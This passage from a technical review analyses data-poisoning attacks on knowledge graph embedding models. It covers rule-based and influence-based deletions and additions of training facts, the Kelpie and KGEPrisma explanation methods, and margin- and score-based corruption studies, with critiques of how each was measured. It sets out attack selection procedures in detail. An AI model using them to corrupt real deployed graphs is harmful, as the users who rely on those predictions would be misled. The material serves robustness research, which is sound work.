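### A fault in the earlier measurements

Betz and colleagues compared their method with the instance attribution attacks of Bhardwaj and colleagues, using the same code, and found a fault in how that code measured damage. It used one filter to select the targets and a smaller one to rank them after the attack, which left out the deleted facts and every test fact that wasn't a target.

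Suppose Karl is affiliated with both Joe and Sue, and the test set contains both facts, but only the one about Joe is a target. The clean measurement leaves Sue out of the ranking because she is a known right answer. The later measurement includes her, so Joe can fall to second place even if the model hasn't changed.

For ComplEx on FB15k-237, this change of filter lowered the targets' MRR from 1.00 to 0.756 without retraining. The complete procedure, with deletions and retraining, lowered it to 0.619, so the filter caused nearly two thirds of the apparent damage.

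The filter probably also caused more than half of the apparent fall in DistMult's MRR to 0.68 after random deletions on FB15k-237. Retraining had looked like the main cause, but with a constant filter, retraining DistMult on the unedited graph lowers its MRR only to about 0.87.

### How mined rules compare with access to the model

Betz and colleagues repeated the experiments with a constant filter. In the addition tests, they added any false facts to this filter. For each model, they attacked 100 test facts that the clean model ranked first in both directions, made one edit per target, and averaged the results over five runs. Each cell shows the MRR after deletions, then the MRR after additions. The MRR was 1.000 before the attacks.

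| Edit chosen by | ComplEx, WN18RR | DistMult, WN18RR | ConvE, WN18RR | ComplEx, FB15k-237 | DistMult, FB15k-237 | ConvE, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, only retraining | 0.981 / 0.983 | 0.992 / 0.993 | 0.998 / 0.999 | 0.853 / 0.865 | 0.865 / 0.870 | 0.821 / 0.820 |
| Chance, near target | 0.890 / 0.982 | 0.916 / 0.995 | 0.901 / 0.999 | 0.873 / 0.863 | 0.869 / 0.870 | 0.818 / 0.788 |
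| Zhang and colleagues | 0.958 / 0.974 | 0.974 / 0.989 | 0.789 / 1.000 | 0.822 / 0.859 | 0.833 / 0.853 | 0.806 / 0.779 |
| Instance similarity (cosine) | 0.282 / 0.893 | 0.246 / 0.894 | 0.981 / 0.997 | 0.829 / 0.859 | 0.828 / 0.845 | 0.789 / 0.804 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.273 / 0.887 | 0.237 / 0.894 | 0.174 / 0.927 | 0.814 / 0.853 | 0.823 / 0.856 | 0.784 / 0.805 |
| Mined rules | 0.278 / 0.874 | 0.244 / 0.876 | 0.175 / 0.878 | 0.817 / 0.856 | 0.822 / 0.843 | 0.775 / 0.799 |

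The top row shows results with no edits in either test, so the gap between its two figures, up to 0.012 on FB15k-237, is a rough measure of the noise.

For deletions, the rules come within 0.01 of the best method for every model on both graphs, including ConvE, where instance similarity fails. An attacker who doesn't know which model the bank uses would therefore do better with rules than with a similarity measure suited to a different model.

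Mined rules have their clearest advantage when adding facts to WN18RR, where they lower ConvE's Hits@1 by 7.3 percentage points more than the next best method. I doubt that the rules themselves explain this advantage, though. Gradient similarity and mined rules do equally well at choosing deletions for ConvE, which suggests that they often start from the same facts when making additions. But they alter those facts differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues insert the entity with the least similar vector, while Betz and colleagues insert one that never occurs with the relation. Applying both alterations to the same facts would show whether this difference explains the advantage.

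The rules do worst at choosing additions on FB15k-237, where even random additions near the target do more damage to ConvE. However, all the methods are weak on this graph. Rule-based deletions lower the MRR by only 0.04 to 0.05 more than retraining alone.

The strong results on WN18RR also come largely from one rule. A typical target fact is that "breakable" is a related form of "break", and AnyBURL explains it by the reversed fact, using a symmetry rule with confidence 0.92. Betz and colleagues found that this rule explains many of their targets, since a model can easily rank such facts first in both directions. In these cases, the attack only deletes the reversed fact, which an attacker could find without a rule miner. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the other mined rules would do.

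### Damaging a whole model with good and bad rules

An attacker may want to lower a model's average accuracy without knowing which predictions users will ask for. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, use rules to do this. They mine the rules with NCRL, a neural network that learns which single relation best summarises a chain of relations. NCRL gives each rule a confidence between 0 and 1, which is a learned score rather than a count of correct predictions.

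For deletions, the attack takes the 50 most confident rules for each relation and removes the facts that these rules derive most confidently. The paper describes these facts as supporting the rules, but its formula gives a fact a positive score only when it is the head of a grounded rule. In the bank's graph, the attack would therefore delete affiliations between people who share an account and keep the ownership facts.

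Deleting these facts is an efficient way to weaken a rule, though it seems backwards because the remaining facts still imply the deleted ones. If the shared-account rule is right for 120 of 200 pairs, deleting 60 of the correct affiliations lowers its confidence from 0.6 to 60/200, or 0.3. Breaking the account links of the same 60 pairs would remove them from both counts, leaving 60/140, or 0.43. A targeted attack can't work this way, because the target fact is missing from the graph and the attacker can delete only the facts in the rule's body.

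For additions, Zhao and colleagues start with the ten least confident rules for each relation and make them worse. They replace one relation r in the rule's body with the relation r' that most often occurs at the same entities, as measured by

correlation of r' with r = (entities with both r and r') / (entities with r).

In the four-fact graph, four entities have an owns link. Two of them also have an is_owned_by link and one has an affiliated_with link, so the attack would replace owns with is_owned_by. The attack then applies the corrupted rules to the graph and adds a sample of the resulting facts.

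On WN18RR, the additions lowered DistMult's test MRR from 0.393 to 0.244, but when Zhao and colleagues picked the replacement relation at random, the MRR was 0.399. If the relation never occurs at the right entities, the corrupted rule has few or no bodies to match and can't generate a consistent set of false facts.

They edited 10% of the training facts, about 8,700 edits on WN18RR and 27,200 on FB15k-237. The table gives Hits@10 over all test facts, in percent. In the deletion and addition columns, the figure before the slash is for random edits and the one after it is for edits chosen with rules.

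| Model | Family | WN18RR, clean | Deletions | Additions | FB15k-237, clean | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | Embedding | 49.9 | 45.2 / 42.4 | 47.1 / 43.2 | 48.2 | 45.4 / 44.8 | 44.3 / 42.3 |
| DistMult | Embedding | 52.9 | 48.3 / 44.9 | 51.6 / 47.7 | 40.4 | 38.5 / 37.5 | 40.9 / 38.3 |
| ComplEx | Embedding | 55.8 | 51.2 / 47.4 | 54.5 / 52.4 | 43.0 | 41.0 / 40.2 | 43.7 / 41.3 |
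| R-GCN | Graph neural network | 42.5 | 38.9 / 35.5 | 41.8 / 42.7 | 42.7 | 40.4 / 39.7 | 39.8 / 40.3 |
| CompGCN | Graph neural network | 53.8 | 48.4 / 44.3 | 51.6 / 52.9 | 53.3 | 49.4 / 49.2 | 52.6 / 53.0 |
| RNNLogic | Rule-based | 52.5 | 46.6 / 36.3 | 50.0 / 42.7 | 48.5 | 45.3 / 38.1 | 47.9 / 47.5 |
| NCRL | Rule-based | 60.9 | 63.1 / 61.1 | 53.0 / 43.7 | 54.1 | 54.0 / 48.4 | 49.9 / 49.2 |

On WN18RR, the chosen deletions reduce the embedding models' Hits@10 by about 15%, but random deletions cause a drop more than half as large. Deletions reduce the graph neural networks' Hits@10 slightly more, while additions have almost no effect on it.

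Deletions on WN18RR don't affect NCRL, but additions reduce its Hits@10 by 28%. This makes sense for a model that answers queries with learned rules. Suppose a bad rule is right for 20 of 400 pairs, and the attacker adds 100 of the rule's false predictions to the graph. The rule's confidence under the counting definition rises from 0.05 to 0.3, and the model may start to use it.

The attack on NCRL still works, though less well, when the rules are not NCRL's own. When Zhao and colleagues used rules from RNNLogic instead, NCRL's Hits@10 fell to 48.0, a larger drop than random additions caused. Additions chosen by gradient similarity, which uses no rules, lowered it to 45.1. NCRL thus seems vulnerable to many kinds of false facts, and rules are only slightly better than gradients for finding them.

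### Why a good explanation can make a poor attack

A fact can explain a prediction without being necessary to it, because another fact may support the same prediction. AnyBURL, which can answer queries itself, scores each candidate by the most confident rule that predicts it. Suppose the symmetry rule for affiliated_with has a confidence of 0.9, the shared-account rule has 0.6, and the best rule in favour of Bob has 0.5. If the fact behind the symmetry rule is deleted, the shared-account rule still gives the original answer a score of 0.6, which ranks it above Bob.

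In one version of the graph, only the reversed fact supports (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe). In another, Karl and Joe also share Account42. The table gives Joe's score in both versions.

| Deleted from the graph | Joe, reversed fact only | Joe, reversed fact and shared account | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) and (Karl, owns, Account42) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

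The attack of Betz and colleagues uses only the most confident rule, so it makes the same deletion in both versions. The explanation is equally good in both, but the deletion changes the answer only in the version where no shared account also supports the answer.

The important property is independence, meaning that the groundings have no fact in common. If Joe both owned and managed Account42, two chains would lead from Karl to Joe, but both would start with (Karl, owns, Account42), so deleting that fact would break both.

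Betz and colleagues found real cases of independent support by attacking the same prediction repeatedly, each time ignoring the facts they had already deleted. For example, the facts in FB15k-237 imply that the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro is Japanese because she was born in Tokyo, which is in Japan. But the dataset also records that she lives in Tokyo and that she is a Japanese voice actor, and AnyBURL has rules that derive her nationality from each of these facts. Betz and colleagues found many such cases in FB15k-237, which they offer as the reason single edits have so little effect there.

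### Necessary and sufficient sets of facts

Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, deal with redundancy by looking for sets of facts. For a prediction such as (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe), they define two kinds of explanation:

- A necessary explanation is the smallest set of training facts about Karl whose removal makes the model answer something other than Joe.
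- A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts about Karl that makes the model answer Joe for other people too, once copied to them.

In the example with two groundings, the necessary explanation contains (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) and one fact about the shared account. Either grounding alone might be sufficient. To test the reversed fact, we could add (Joe, affiliated_with, Ann) for some unconnected customer Ann and see whether the model then ranks Joe first for her. A necessary explanation is therefore a deletion attack without a fixed budget, while a sufficient one is closer to a method of promoting a false fact.

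The program Kelpie estimates the effect of removing a set of Karl's facts without retraining the whole model. It creates a copy of Karl with a random vector and trains only that vector, using Karl's remaining facts. It then compares the resulting rank of Joe with the rank from another copy trained on all of Karl's facts. To keep the search manageable, it considers only sets of at most four facts, drawn from the 20 that lead most directly to Joe.

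Unlike the influence estimates for single facts, this method can detect that two facts support each other. But it can miss effects that pass through other entities, because Joe's vector stays fixed.

Rossi and colleagues tested it on 100 correct predictions per model and graph. They deleted the facts and retrained the model from scratch. The table gives the loss in Hits@1, in percentage points.

| Graph and deletions | TransE | ComplEx | ConvE |
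|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, one fact | 79 | 70 | 78 |
| WN18RR, up to four facts | 92 | 98 | 98 |
| FB15k-237, one fact | 38 | 44 | 29 |
| FB15k-237, up to four facts | 54 | 59 | 43 |
| YAGO3-10, one fact | 64 | 87 | 86 |
| YAGO3-10, up to four facts | 74 | 96 | 98 |

In one example from YAGO3-10, the model predicts that the town of Penarth is in Wales. The older single-fact methods selected the fact that Penarth is in South Wales, but deleting it didn't change the prediction. Kelpie also selected the facts that Penarth is in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan, and deleting all three changed the prediction.

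However, larger sets do more damage partly because they remove more data. The average entity in WN18RR has only about four training facts, so deleting any three of them removes most of the model's information about that entity. Rossi and colleagues checked that their sets contain few superfluous facts by deleting only a random part of each set, which reduced the loss in Hits@1 by 39% to 76%. Deleting the same number of random facts about the same entity would be a better test of whether Kelpie chose the right ones.

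For ComplEx on WN18RR, necessary explanations contained 3.2 facts on average, while sufficient ones always contained one. Copying that fact to another entity made the model rank the predicted answer first in 83% of cases. An attacker may therefore find it easier to create a false prediction than to remove a true one.

*Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* argues that comparisons should consider an explanation's size as well as its effect, since a set of four facts isn't necessarily better than a single fact with half the effect. It also criticises Kelpie's version of sufficiency. If a graph places Paris in Île-de-France, Île-de-France in France, and France in Europe, the three facts together imply that Paris is in Europe. Kelpie can return only the first, because the others don't mention Paris.

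The same paper compares the methods on 50 predictions that ComplEx ranked first on FB15k-237. Kelpie deleted an average of 3.9 facts per prediction and displaced 28% of the answers. When each method deleted only one fact per prediction, Kelpie displaced 22%, the method of Zhang and colleagues 20%, mined rules 14% and CRIAGE 4%. Mined rules displaced only three fewer answers than the method of Zhang and colleagues, but the difference suggests that the tie in the earlier experiment may not hold everywhere.

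Kelpie's 28% is also less than half of the 59% that Rossi and colleagues report for the same kind of model on the same graph. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025) note in *GRainsaCK* that this field has no standard way to evaluate explanations, and they offer software that runs every step, from training to evaluation, under one protocol.

### When the best rule misses what the model uses

A rule miner that does not use the model must give the same explanation for a prediction by TransE as for the same prediction by DistMult, even if the two models reach it in different ways. *From Latent to Lucid* (Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues, 2024) introduces KGEPrisma, which starts from the model's vectors instead. It finds the 40 training facts whose vectors are closest to the prediction's. It then looks for patterns of relations that are common around these facts but rare around corrupted versions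 of them, and applies the best pattern to the prediction.

The evaluation compared KGEPrisma with other methods on 30 predictions that each model ranked first, over ten runs. The table gives the MRR after deleting every fact in each explanation and retraining the model. The KGEPrisma results use a linear model to select patterns.

| Explanation from | TransE, WN18RR | DistMult, WN18RR | ConvE, WN18RR | TransE, KINSHIP | DistMult, KINSHIP | ConvE, KINSHIP |
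|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion, only retraining | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Mined rules | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Kelpie | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| KGEPrisma | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The methods delete different numbers of facts, so small differences in their results mean little. But mined rules clearly fail against TransE on KINSHIP. They leave its MRR at 0.60, while Kelpie and the method of Zhang and colleagues lower it to 0.05. Wehner and colleagues examined the explanations and concluded that TransE relies mainly on inverse relations on this dataset. Kelpie and Zhang's method consistently found the inverse facts. Mined rules and KGEPrisma often picked other patterns, which were sensible reasons for the prediction but not the ones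 TransE depended on.

On WN18RR, the rules sometimes gave no explanation. In one case, TransE predicted that "bacteria family" is the more general term for a particular family of bacteria. The fact that usually explains such predictions was missing. The remaining evidence was a chain of three facts, which KGEPrisma found but which was one fact longer than the rule miner allowed.

### What success without access to the model shows

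Betz and colleagues assume that embedding models encode the graph's regularities and that rules can express them. They call the success of their attack surprising and take it as evidence that rules can partly explain embedding models after the fact. There is good evidence, at least on WN18RR, that rules can find the facts that matter, but this does not establish that the models use those facts in the way the rules describe.

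The model and the rule miner learn from the same graph, so they can depend on the same facts for different reasons. For example, deleting (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) could harm one model because it treats affiliated_with as symmetric. The same deletion could harm another model, such as the TransE variant with frozen relation vectors that Douglas and colleagues trained, only because it places linked entities close together.

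Composition is a clearer example, because DistMult can't usefully represent it as a general rule. Deleting Sawashiro's birthplace could still lower the rank of her correct nationality in DistMult, because that fact helps keep her vector near those of other people born in Tokyo, most of whom are Japanese. An attacker could therefore use the rule to find an influential fact even though the rule doesn't describe how the model uses that fact.

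On FB15k-237, Zhao and colleagues' deletions lowered Hits@10 more than random deletions did, by 7.2 points for RNNLogic and 5.6 points for NCRL, two models that infer answers with rules. The difference was only about one point for the three embedding models. This suggests that embedding models depend much less on these rules, but the result varies with the source of the rules. When the rules came from RNNLogic, TransE lost 2.7 points more than with random deletions, and NCRL lost nothing.

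A more direct test would replace (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) with a fact that links the two through an unrelated relation, instead of deleting it. If the prediction fails as often as it does after a deletion, the rule is a plausible account of what the model learned. If the model usually still makes the prediction, a link between Joe and Karl was enough to support it, even through an unrelated relation.

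## Margins, density and redundant support

A rule miner can find an influential fact only if the fact fits a rule. Other properties might identify influential facts in any graph: how clearly the model separates a fact from false alternatives, how many other facts mention the same entities, or how many correct answers a query has. Two studies from 2026 test this by editing large numbers of training facts and retraining the model.

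### The separation margin

In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues measure how clearly a trained model prefers each training fact to its competitors. For a fact (s, r, o), they score every entity as an answer to (s, r, ?) and set aside the answers that are in the training graph. The boundary b(s, r) is the 99th percentile of the remaining scores, so 1% of the competitors score above it. The fact's separation margin is

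margin of (s, r, o) = score of (s, r, o) − b(s, r).

With the vectors used earlier, DistMult gives the training fact (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) a score of 2. Suppose the bank's full graph has 1,001 entities, so Karl has 1,000 competitors, and ten of them score above 1.5. The boundary is then about 1.5 and the margin about 0.5. If four of those ten score above 2, Karl ranks only fifth.

A positive margin therefore doesn't mean the model ranks a fact first. The top 1% of candidates is about 409 entities in WN18RR and 145 in FB15k-237, but only one in KINSHIP, so the same margin can correspond to very different ranks.

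Memariani and colleagues compare each fact only with competitors for the same query because each relation has its own spread of scores, but the resulting margins still depend on the relation's scale. In DistMult, doubling a relation's vector doubles every score and margin for that relation without changing any ranking. If we sort all the facts in a graph by margin, the order therefore partly reflects the lengths of the relation vectors.

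### Plausible facts and influential facts

The margin and the score both describe how well a fact fits the trained vectors, while influence is how far predictions would move without the fact. In tests by Pezeshkpour and colleagues on two tiny graphs, a candidate's own score had almost no correlation with its influence.

Suppose the bank's graph records that Karl owns Account42, manages it and pays his rent from it. The model may score the ownership fact very highly, but if that fact is removed, the other two still keep Karl's vector near the account's. Another fact links Karl to a company that appears nowhere else in the graph. That fact may score lower, but the company's vector depends on it entirely.

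Scores take much less computation than influence, so it would be useful in practice to know whether the facts in some part of the score or margin distribution tend to be more influential than others.

### Deleting facts with low, middling and high margins

Memariani and colleagues used seven graphs. Five are familiar, and the other two are Nations, with 14 entities, and CoDEx-S, with 2,034 entities from Wikidata. They trained DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE, along with TransH, MuRE and Keci, which are new here. TransH resembles TransE but first projects the entities onto a plane specific to the relation. MuRE rescales vectors differently for each relation before comparing them, and Keci generalises DistMult and ComplEx using a different algebra.

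For each model and graph, they sorted the training facts by margin and deleted between 2% and 10% of them in six different ways:

- the facts with the lowest margins
- an even sample from the 20th to the 40th percentile
- an even sample from the 40th to the 60th percentile
- an even sample from the 60th to the 80th percentile
- the facts with the highest margins
- a random sample

They then retrained the model and measured its MRR on the test set. The study included 5,082 runs in total, counting the additions and the ensemble experiments described below, and 42 clean models.

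The largest losses usually came from the three middle samples and rarely from random deletion. Both findings are modest evidence, because if all six methods were equally harmful, the three middle samples would still cause the largest loss half the time, and random deletion only one time in six.

Facts in the middle of the distribution aren't necessarily close to the boundary, either. DistMult's average margin on WN18RR is 13.4, so a fact in the middle there probably scores well above its competitors. RotatE's average on UMLS is −3.65, so a fact in the middle there probably falls below the boundary. The experiment supports a claim about facts that are in the middle for their own model and graph, but not a general claim that facts near the boundary matter most.

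The table shows the largest loss of MRR after deleting 10% of the facts and lists the graphs in order of density. Keci has its own column because its results are erratic.

| Graph | Density | Average loss, five models | Range | Loss, Keci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 284.6 | 12.1% | 10.0–18.2% | 14.1% |
| KINSHIP | 205.5 | 15.2% | 12.8–19.6% | 17.9% |
| UMLS | 96.7 | 22.7% | 18.6–24.7% | 23.6% |
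| FB15k-237 | 42.7 | 13.5% | 7.1–18.0% | 60.9% |
| CoDEx-S | 35.9 | 16.9% | 15.3–18.1% | 19.1% |
| NELL-995 | 5.2 | 11.3% | 6.5–13.7% | 11.5% |
| WN18RR | 4.5 | 18.9% | 14.7–22.3% | 37.3% |

Density doesn't predict these losses. UMLS is almost 19 times as dense as NELL-995 and loses twice as much. But a percentage budget hides the main way density should protect a graph. Deleting 10% of the facts removes about a tenth of the average entity's evidence in any graph, whereas deleting a single fact matters much more in a sparse one.

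The paper reports only the strongest result for each combination, so the table doesn't show how much the choice of facts added to the loss. Zhao and colleagues also deleted 10% of the facts at random, which lowered DistMult's MRR by 9.7% on WN18RR and 7.6% on FB15k-237, compared with 17.9% and 17.1% in the margin experiment. If the two set-ups are comparable, choosing facts by margin roughly doubled the loss.

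### Adding facts the model finds likely or unlikely

For additions, Memariani and colleagues combined the subject and relation of a training fact with an object that the graph doesn't list for that pair. They chose objects from across the same query's margin distribution, from the worst-scoring candidate to the best.

Adding low-margin facts usually did the most harm. These facts contradict what the model has learned, so training on them distorts the vectors. But additions did less damage than deletions. When the added facts equalled 10% of the training set, the largest loss on WN18RR was 14.2% for TransH, 12.1% for MuRE, 3.6% for DistMult and 1.5% for ComplEx. RotatE lost almost nothing on KINSHIP at any budget.

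Adding high-margin facts often improved the model. The largest gains at the 10% budget include 18.2% for TransH on Nations and 11.4% for DistMult on CoDEx-S. Memariani and colleagues compare adding these facts to self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident guesses. In an incomplete graph, many of those guesses are true facts that nobody recorded. On WN18RR, however, no method of choosing additions improved Keci or MuRE at any budget.

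The procedure excludes only candidates already in the training graph, so some of the added facts are probably answers from the test set. It doesn't use the test set to choose them, so this is a fair way to improve a model. But part of the gain may come from reinforcing correct guesses about test queries rather than from learning something more general.

### Choosing facts with other models

If margins reflected only the quirks of one scoring function, facts chosen using other models' margins should have much less effect. Memariani and colleagues tested this with an ensemble. They converted each model's margins to percentile ranks, because raw margins aren't comparable between models. They then averaged the ranks across models and repeated all the deletions and additions using the averaged ranks.

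The overall pattern stayed the same, and on the sparse graphs the ensemble often chose better than the model itself:

| Graph and edits | Model | Chosen with own margins | Chosen by ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, 10% deleted | DistMult | −17.9% | −30.6% |
| WN18RR, 10% deleted | ComplEx | −22.3% | −32.8% |
| WN18RR, 10% deleted | RotatE | −18.1% | −17.4% |
| NELL-995, 10% added | ComplEx | +8.3% | +20.0% |
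| NELL-995, 10% added | Keci | +3.1% | +17.0% |

Averaging probably removes some of the random variation from a single training run, which would help with deletions. For additions, a model may learn more from other models' predictions than from its own.

A ranking of facts averaged over several models identifies influential facts for both DistMult, which must treat every relation as symmetric, and RotatE, which need not. This suggests that at least part of a fact's influence comes from the graph and the shared task of ranking answers, regardless of which relation patterns the scoring function can represent.

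### Signs of instability

In *Mind The Margins*, damage often doesn't increase when more facts are deleted. Keci's loss on FB15k-237 is 23.7% when 6% of the facts are deleted, 12.3% at 8% and 60.9% at 10%. In 24 of the 42 combinations of model and graph, a larger deletion budget does less damage than the next smaller one at least once. UMLS is the only graph with no such reversal.

The number of runs works out to one per setting, so the results don't average out chance variation between training runs. Each clean model also comes from a single run, and an unusually good one would exaggerate every loss calculated from it.

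The same 60.9% loss for Keci also appears in the ensemble results. Two different rankings of the facts would be unlikely to produce the same loss, but both experiments include random deletion, which ignores the rankings. The study's most dramatic result therefore probably comes from the random baseline, and a failed training run would explain it better than which facts were deleted.

### Corrupting facts by their score

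In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues use the plain score instead of the margin and run every setting with six seeds. Their baseline, from *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), corrupts randomly chosen facts.

The same team's earlier study, *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (2024), trained five models on five graphs after randomly replacing the subject or the relation in between 1% and 64% of the training examples. On four of the graphs, the performance of nearly all the models had clearly declined once 32% of the examples were corrupted, although MuRE and Keci already did worse at 8% on FB15k-237. Corruption had little or no effect on NELL-995. Small amounts improved some models, such as DistMult on UMLS, and Kapoor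 and colleagues suggest that the noise kept these models from overfitting.

Memariani and colleagues sort the training facts by score and divide them into ten equal groups. They take facts from one group at a time, amounting to 2%, 4% or 6% of the training set, and replace the subject, relation or object of each with a random alternative. Each edit therefore removes a true fact and adds one that is almost certainly false. They tested eight models on five graphs and report a total of 9,792 runs. The settings they describe add up to 8,160, and the stated total would fit a sixth graph, for which they report no results.

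The table gives the loss in MRR at the 6% budget for four of the models. The first figure is for random corruption and the second for the most damaging of the ten groups.

| Graph | TransH | DistMult | ComplEx | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 5.9% / 20.6% | 8.4% / 13.3% | 9.8% / 12.5% | 6.5% / 8.5% |
| UMLS | 9.1% / 12.4% | 14.7% / 16.5% | 14.9% / 16.9% | 10.1% / 6.3% |
| FB15k-237 | 4.4% / 6.3% | 8.2% / 12.4% | 6.6% / 11.8% | 4.5% / 4.9% |
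| NELL-995 | 11.5% / 15.0% | 2.9% / 11.9% | 6.3% / 13.9% | 5.2% / 9.0% |
| WN18RR | 10.2% / 13.8% | 12.2% / 13.5% | 17.2% / 25.8% | 6.9% / 14.6% |

On the three dense graphs (KINSHIP, UMLS and FB15k-237), the most damaging facts usually had middling to high scores, though not the very highest. On NELL-995 and WN18RR, their scores were more often in the lower half, and the pattern varied much more between models.

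### The advantage of picking the best of ten

The first figure in each cell is a single baseline and the second is the worst of ten results, so the comparison favours the score-based attack even if the scores are useless. A random sample takes about a tenth of its facts from each group. If the damage from individual edits adds up, random corruption therefore does about as much damage as the average group, and the worst group does at least that much. Noise widens the gap, because the worst of ten noisy results is likely to be one that noise made worse. Random corruption did more damage than the worst group in only five of the 120 combinations of model, graph and budget. Two of these were for RotatE on UMLS, which suggests either noise or that spreading edits over all ten groups can do extra harm.

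How much noise adds depends on the model. When Méroué and colleagues retrained RotatE on the unedited WN18RR, its MRR was 0.326 with a standard deviation of 0.039, or 12%. Averaging six such runs leaves an error of about five percentage points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst of ten groups would look about 7.5 points worse than the baseline by chance alone, close to the 7.7-point gap in the table. DistMult's MRR barely varied in the same study, so chance would add very little to its results. TransH's gap of almost 15 points on KINSHIP is also too large to dismiss without evidence of similar instability there.

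The significance tests are better evidence than these maxima. Memariani and colleagues compared each group with the baseline, pairing runs that used the same seed. Of these 1,200 comparisons, about 30 should show significantly more damage than the baseline by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Chance would spread such results over all ten groups, but on the dense graphs the significant results cluster in the upper half, with fewer in the top group. Researchers could measure the size of the effect fairly by using half of the seeds to choose the most damaging group and the other half to measure its damage.

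Sorting by raw score also mixes relations whose scores aren't comparable. WN18RR has only 11 relations, so one group may consist largely of facts with the same relation. An apparent effect of low scores could then be an effect of that relation, including any pattern it follows.

### Density as an explanation

Zhang and colleagues use density to explain why damage was greater on WN18 than on FB15k, and Zhao and colleagues explain the larger losses on WN18RR than on FB15k-237 the same way. Random deletions by Zhao and colleagues also hurt DistMult more on WN18RR, which fits this explanation.

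But graphs that differ in density also differ in other ways. For example, swapped facts reveal many test answers in WN18RR but none in FB15k-237. Comparing subgraphs of a single dataset avoids some of these differences. *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind Structural Influences on Link Prediction* (2025) sampled 60 connected subgraphs of FB15k-237 and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.59 between density and accuracy. Accuracy was more closely related to how unevenly the facts were spread over the relations. The study didn't attack any models, but attacking models trained on the same subgraphs could show whether density still predicts damage after controlling for relation imbalance.

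The two 2026 studies report densities that differ by a factor of two for all five graphs they share. KINSHIP, for example, has a density of 205.5 in one and 102.75 in the other. Both papers give the same formula, but *When Confidence Turns Against You* leaves out the factor of two in its figures. This doesn't change how the graphs rank by density.

### Redundant support

Memariani and colleagues explain both sets of results by redundant support, meaning other training facts that support the same prediction. On this account, deleting a low-margin fact changes little because the model had barely learned it, and deleting a high-margin fact changes little because a fact with such a high score usually has many others supporting it. Deleting a fact in between has more effect because the model has learned it well enough for it to matter and fewer other facts can replace it. In a sparse graph, even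 a poorly learned fact may be one of the few that constrain an entity's vector, which would explain why low-scoring facts matter more there.

Good independent evidence supports the claim about high-margin facts. Betz and colleagues found several separate derivations for many predictions in FB15k-237, and Rossi and colleagues could often change an answer by deleting up to four facts when deleting one had failed.

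The argument about low-margin facts is less convincing. Under the logistic loss, the lower a fact's score, the harder it pulls on the vectors, so a badly fitting fact still affects training. Its fit stays bad because other facts pull harder in other directions. Deleting it can let those facts fit better, which would explain why deletions occasionally raised the MRR. This may also explain the small average damage better than weak representation does.

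Neither study counts the supporting facts, so redundancy remains an interpretation of the results. A rule miner could count how many independent groundings support each deleted fact's conclusion. If redundancy is the explanation, deleting high-margin facts with a single grounding should do much more damage than deleting high-margin facts with several.

Density is a poor substitute for such a count. Wehner and colleagues ruined most of TransE's correct predictions on KINSHIP by deleting the facts that Kelpie selected, even though entities in that dataset appear in a great many facts. The selected facts were mostly inverses of the predictions. Karl may appear in hundreds of facts, but if the model can infer his affiliates from only one of them, the rest offer little protection.

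Relation patterns therefore matter in a way that margins and density don't capture, because they help determine which facts can replace one another. If the graph contains both (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) and (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl), DistMult gives both facts the same score, so either one fully supports the other. In TransE, the second fact supports the first much less, unless the relation vector is close to zero.

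### Queries with many right answers

A low margin can also mean that a query has many right answers. Suppose Joe the mobster has 30 real affiliates whom the graph doesn't list, and the model correctly gives each a score of about 3. They count as competitors because the calculation sets aside only answers in the training graph. The boundary for (Joe, affiliated_with, ?) rises from 1.5 to about 3, and the margin of (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) falls from 0.5 to about −1, although its score is still 2.

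Memariani and colleagues found that the typical margin varies with the number of answers a query has in the training graph. They emphasize this point for WN18RR, where most facts belong to relations that link one entity to many others. A middling or low margin there may only mean that the query has many plausible answers, and the fact can still be important.

The margin also depends on the direction in which the graph records a fact. For (Karl, born_in, United States), the competitors are mostly other places, and only one answer is right. If the graph recorded (United States, birthplace_of, Karl) instead, Karl would compete with everyone else born there, including people whose birthplace is missing from the graph. The two versions contain the same information but could fall at opposite ends of the margin distribution.

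When a question has many right answers, such as who was born in the United States, the fact behind each answer is redundant for one of its entities but not for the other. If we delete the fact that Karl was born there, thousands of similar facts still determine the vector for the United States, but Karl may have no other fact that indicates his birthplace. A prediction about the country would hardly change, while one about Karl's nationality could fail.

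### From average accuracy to a chosen prediction

Both 2026 studies measure MRR over the whole test set. Deleting 10% of FB15k-237 removes about 27,000 facts, and the result shows how much those facts matter to predictions overall. An attacker who wants to change one answer needs to delete the few facts that support it, and these may belong to a group whose deletion does little damage on average.

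WN18RR probably contains many such cases. Deleting the reversed fact can ruin DistMult's prediction that "breakable" is a related form of "break". But DistMult also predicts the reversed fact easily, so its margin is likely to be high. An attacker who followed the averages and deleted only facts with middling margins would leave it in place.

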